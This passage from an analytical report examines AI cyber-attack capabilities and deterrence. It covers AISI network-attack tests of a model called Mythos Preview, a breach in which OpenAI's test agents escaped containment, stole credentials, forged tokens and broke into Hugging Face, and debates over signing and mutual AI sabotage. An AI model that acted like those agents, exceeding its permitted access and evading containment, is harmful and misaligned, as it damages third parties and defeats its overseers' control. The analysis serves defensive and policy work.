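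With only ten attempts each, two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. However, the newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulation, which focuses on industrial control systems and which the April version had failed to finish. Together, the two results make a real improvement more likely.

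The network had no active defenders and no defensive tools such as EDR, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It plans tests with endpoint detection and staff who respond in real time.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network, and that a defender now has a fixed, independent chance of catching and stopping it at each of the 32 steps. With a 5% chance per step, the model finishes

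0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12, or 12% of its attempts.

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Attempts finished |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

The percentages are invented, and a model that tried to avoid detection would do better than the table shows. Slow responses like those at OpenAI and Hugging Face would also move the defender closer to the top row.

### Agents that share their progress

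Each of AISI's attempts started from the beginning. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents passed what they found, including stolen credentials, to other agents, which changes how much protection multiple layers provide together.

Take three independent layers that each let through one attempt in ten, so that a single agent gets past all of them 0.1% of the time. If 60 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6%. Now let the agents pool their progress, with 20 of them working on each layer and every success available to all. The chance of getting through everything becomes

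(1 − 0.9²⁰)³ ≈ 0.68, or 68%.

The layers are as strong as before and still fail independently, but the attackers are more than ten times as likely to succeed because each can continue from where another stopped. Human hacking teams also share their progress, but a team of 60 people is expensive. Defenders can best respond by replacing credentials often and rebuilding machines from clean copies, so that shared progress is soon lost and, for example, a password that one agent posted on Monday no longer works for the others on Tuesday.

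### How far this carries over to military networks

AISI's tests start with the model already inside the network. Getting in is often the hardest part of attacking an isolated missile warning system, so the tests are more useful for judging what could happen after an insider or an infected drive has given the attacker access. They also apply fairly directly to defence contractors' office networks, which are connected to the internet.

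Isolation also limits the attacker's computing power. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to that limit. A model as large as Mythos Preview runs in a data centre, which malware on an isolated network can't contact. The attacker would have to build a much smaller model into the malware or plan every step in advance.

Hugging Face was better defended than the test network, but how much better is disputed. OpenAI describes the targets as "hardened production environments". According to Tech Trenches, Hugging Face considered the weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human attacker could also have found them. Hugging Face's account is more convincing because it is less flattering to its own security, while OpenAI's description makes its models look more impressive and its failure to contain them more excusable.

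The agents entered through servers that automatically process datasets uploaded by strangers. A warning centre that merges satellite images from companies and allies also has to open outside files automatically, although warning centres don't accept files from the public. It can open these files on separate machines that hold no credentials and pass on only the finished image.

*Tipping the Scales*, a September 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, anticipated attacks carried out from start to finish without human involvement. It warned that such attacks could support an invasion and leave people less able to de-escalate. The breach is evidence that this automation is possible against a civilian company, but it provides little evidence about the military effects because the agents had no orders to disrupt anything.

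### What signatures would have limited

If developers sign their models on their own computers and keep the keys there, users who check the signatures will reject any copy that an intruder at Hugging Face has altered. Hugging Face could also have checked every signed file after the attack and told users that the files still matched their signatures, which would have been stronger assurance than reporting no evidence of tampering.

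This protection depends on where the signing key is kept. The agents stole keys for signing access tokens from both companies' systems and used them to forge tokens that the systems accepted as genuine. If Hugging Face signed models on users' behalf with a key on its production servers, a similar theft would let an intruder sign altered models.

Users also have to check a file's hash, because a false file can carry a trusted name. On OpenAI's network, agents stored their own software package under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program ran it, but a program that requested the package by name could have received the false version. If the program had also compared the package with a hash recorded earlier, it would have rejected it. The same check protects a ministry that downloads a model, if the hash comes directly from the developer.

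Signatures would not have stopped the agents from copying private code and datasets, because copying a file does not alter it. They would have stopped the malicious datasets that gave the agents their first access only if Hugging Face had refused to process files without a signature from someone it trusted. Such a rule would be impractical for a site that anyone can upload to, but a warning centre with a dozen known data suppliers could adopt it.

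## The proposal to deter by mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that great powers can deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI as long as each can sabotage the other's attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Security advice usually assumes that owners should make a data centre as hard to sabotage as they can afford, but the paper disagrees about the largest AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

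The proposal concerns frontier models held as strategic assets, not missile warning software. A state that followed it would deliberately leave some of its most valuable computing exposed.

### From spying to missiles

The argument starts with superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. They therefore have a strong motive to stop such a project early. If they also have the means, a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start the project.

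Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. They say that data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. It would begin with spying on the project and continue with covert degradation, such as planting faults that spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks would come next, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at every step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation and concludes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

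### Why a fortress could look like an attack plan

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare fortified data centres to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A purely defensive system can make a first strike more attractive to its owner. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield makes little difference if the other side attacks first with everything it has. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 missiles, the shield can stop all 100 that remain.

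An AI project in a bunker with its own power plant could cause similar alarm. Rivals might conclude that the owner was preparing a breakout, an attempt to gain dominance that nobody could interrupt, and attack before the bunker was finished. Construction takes years, so they would have time to consider an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state which hardens its project and also refuses to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. Construction alone is much weaker evidence of such intentions, because a company that only fears thieves might build something similar.

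MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and offer US action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. But Iran is much weaker than the United States, while MAIM has to work between powers that can both retaliate with great force.

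### The case for hardening

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants government-audited data centres, security clearances and state secrecy for the riskiest models, with lighter rules for the rest. He cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI, which found that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. At that price, criminals and small states could sabotage a project, not just the great powers that MAIM is supposed to keep in balance.

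Weak protection also makes weights easier to steal, and stolen weights can spread. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights away from criminals and terrorists, but they consider it implausible that a company could protect them from a superpower. On RAND's scale, their goal is closer to SL3 than to SL5. But a state that steals weights may fail to guard them. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA.

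Armed forces also can't rely on a system that an opponent can switch off. If a planning assistant runs in an exposed data centre, an opponent could disable it during a conventional war unrelated to superintelligence. An attack on a site that also supports nuclear command could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

### What rivals can see

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as clear red lines and good visibility. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers.

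The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, doubts that anyone could enforce this line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no particular day when a project crosses the line. A model trained to write better software may also become better at AI research without anyone intending it, and developers can improve a model considerably after its main training. MIRI adds that a recursion might happen too fast for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Both views are forecasts, and a state planning to interrupt the process would need an accurate one.

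Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can deter even if they are vague. US generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid to test where that line is. This is weak evidence, because states may have other reasons to leave the grid alone. A rival's training run may also be less obvious than a blackout, which people notice within minutes.

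AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), also by Arnold, argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A satellite can photograph a data centre and measure its heat, but it can't show whether the computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could threaten something else, such as a rival's other industries, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

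A state with poor information could attack a harmless project or mistake an accident for sabotage. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither wants a fire, but they can provoke each other until they start one by accident. Generous and colleagues add that states have not agreed on how serious an attack on AI infrastructure would be, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war.

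Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government could attack a rival's data centre even without such a doctrine. But they also want international norms to become more permissive of such sabotage, which could make governments quicker to try it.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

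MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI projects rather than stop them. If an attacker corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to a saved copy of the model. Destroying the hardware is difficult when it is spread over many sites, comes from different manufacturers and belongs to different companies. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, by MIRI's account. If an attack put 11% of a project's computers out of action for good, a year's work would take

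1 / 0.89 ≈ 1.12 years,

or about six weeks longer. In two series of war games that MIRI mentions, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

A delay can still matter, because dominance depends on being ahead. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. A six-week delay would erase half of a three-month lead if the rival lost no time itself.

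Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a problem with the incentives. Giving up a project costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the project costs 10 and sabotage succeeds 80% of the time. The state can then expect

0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

from trying and nothing from giving up. To deter it, rivals would have to raise their success rate above 90% or threaten further punishment. MIRI makes a similar argument and warns that punishment, such as attacks on targets other than AI, would be much more likely to escalate.

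Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop the project, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods if others threatened mainly the riskiest ones. That is plausible, but more modest than "assured" malfunction. A government that fears for its survival might not be satisfied with slowing its rival down.

MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to observe and disrupt, but a line there would also delay many of AI's benefits.

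### Which protections can coexist with deterrence

A state can adopt some security measures and not others, judging each by how it affects a rival's ability to see the project and, if necessary, stop it.

| Measure | What the owner gains | What a worried rival loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights, limits on outgoing data | Protection against theft | Little, except some chances to spy |
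| Signed training data and software | Protection against hidden manipulation | The ability to spoil training secretly |
| Small hardened site for military models | Reliable service in a crisis | Little, if the site is too small to train frontier models |
| Inspections | A calmer rival, but some risk to secrets | Nothing |
| Bunkers and air defences for frontier training | Protection against physical attack | The last means of stopping the project |
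| Training spread over many secret sites | Protection against outages and attacks | Both visibility and the ability to stop it |

Protection against theft looks compatible with MAIM because a rival that can't copy a model's weights can still cut the power to the data centre. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Strong computer security also keeps out spies who might have reported that a project was harmless. The project's owner therefore needs to offer inspections as its security improves.

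Inspections are technically difficult because the inspector has to suspect the owner of the machines. Attestation from secure enclaves is poor evidence because the owner has the physical access needed to forge it with an interposer. A hash tree is more useful. The owner could use one to record every training run in an append-only log, give inspectors the signed root, and then show them only the entries the inspectors select. The log would reveal later changes, but not runs that the owner never recorded. Inspectors could look for those by measuring the site's electricity use from outside. If a site draws 1,000 megawatts and the recorded work accounts for 600, the owner has to explain the other 400.

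Size could also help rivals distinguish a military site from a frontier project. Suppose a training run needs 1,000 megawatts for 100 days. A hardened 10-megawatt site with equally efficient chips would need

1,000 × 100 / 10 = 10,000 days,

or about 27 years. A defence ministry could run finished models there without appearing to prepare a breakout. A hundred such sites, linked together, would be a different matter, so any agreed limit should apply to the total. A missile classifier on its own isolated network needs so little computing that it can have every available protection.

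The SL5 draft is harder to classify. Its locked rooms, vetted staff and electromagnetic shielding protect against theft but not missiles, so they don't by themselves prevent a rival from stopping a project. However, a rival watching construction by satellite may not be able to tell a shielded building from a bunker. Letting inspectors visit during construction would help, and would reveal less than letting them visit after the model weights arrive.

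The real conflict is over bunkers and secret, dispersed sites for frontier training. An owner who forgoes them accepts that a rival could destroy the project, but an owner who builds them has to hope that the rival doesn't attack first.

### Declaring a response to theft

A government can also try to deter theft by threatening to punish the thief. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed a US strategy to deter both the theft of model weights and attacks on AI infrastructure. A detailed and largely classified policy would guide officials, while a short public statement would not specify the exact response. Gekker and colleagues argue that foreign governments may currently regard such attacks as an acceptable risk because the targets belong to private companies and the US government has made no clear commitment to protect them.

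The proposal came first in their workshop's ranking with an average importance score of 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies (46.75). The margin means little. Participants rated each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Only one set of ratings from a group of up to 14 people gives the published average. Nine people must have rated the proposal, with four giving it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2:

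(4 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 0) / 9 ≈ 46.89

If one of the four had given it a 4 instead, the average would have been 36.89 and the proposal would have come seventh. It scored 0.18 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 2.29 for the best idea, an open library of AI security materials. That measure accounts for how much effort an idea requires and how many others are already working on it.

Gekker and colleagues see risks in their own proposal. A rigid public promise could force the government to escalate, and enemies could learn from a list of protected AI assets which ones are most worth attacking. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with MAIM, because a government that promises to punish attacks on its own data centres while threatening to sabotage those of others can hardly claim to defend a common rule. A declaration that covered only theft would avoid this contradiction.

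### Proving who did it

Punishment deters only a thief who expects the victim to identify him. Suppose stolen weights are worth $200 million to a state. If it expects an 80% chance of being identified and punished, the penalty has to exceed

$200 million / 0.8 = $250 million.

If the chance falls to 20%, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion, and a response that severe is harder to justify when the evidence is doubtful.

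According to Gekker and colleagues, the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation, but it finds it much harder to prove this in public without revealing its sources. Generous and colleagues fear that AI will make attribution harder still. Satellites can detect where a missile came from, and laboratories can analyse the debris of a nuclear explosion, but an AI-designed cyberattack might leave no comparable evidence, and AI-generated disinformation could implicate the wrong country.

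The breach of Hugging Face illustrates the risk of retaliating quickly. If investigators had first suspected a foreign state instead of OpenAI's test, automatic sanctions would have been dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because fear of losing a project to sabotage can deter a state regardless of who the saboteur might be. But they also want states to use sabotage to signal growing alarm, which works only if the victim recognises the sabotage and knows who is behind it. Developers who mistake a planted fault for an ordinary bug will repair it and continue. If they blame the wrong country, their government may retaliate against it.

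A government can reduce this risk by matching its response to the strength of its evidence. For example, it could confront the suspected state privately on the basis of secret intelligence and reserve broad sanctions for cases it can prove to its allies. Private warnings are less frightening than public punishment, but they are easier to withdraw if the accusation turns out to be wrong.
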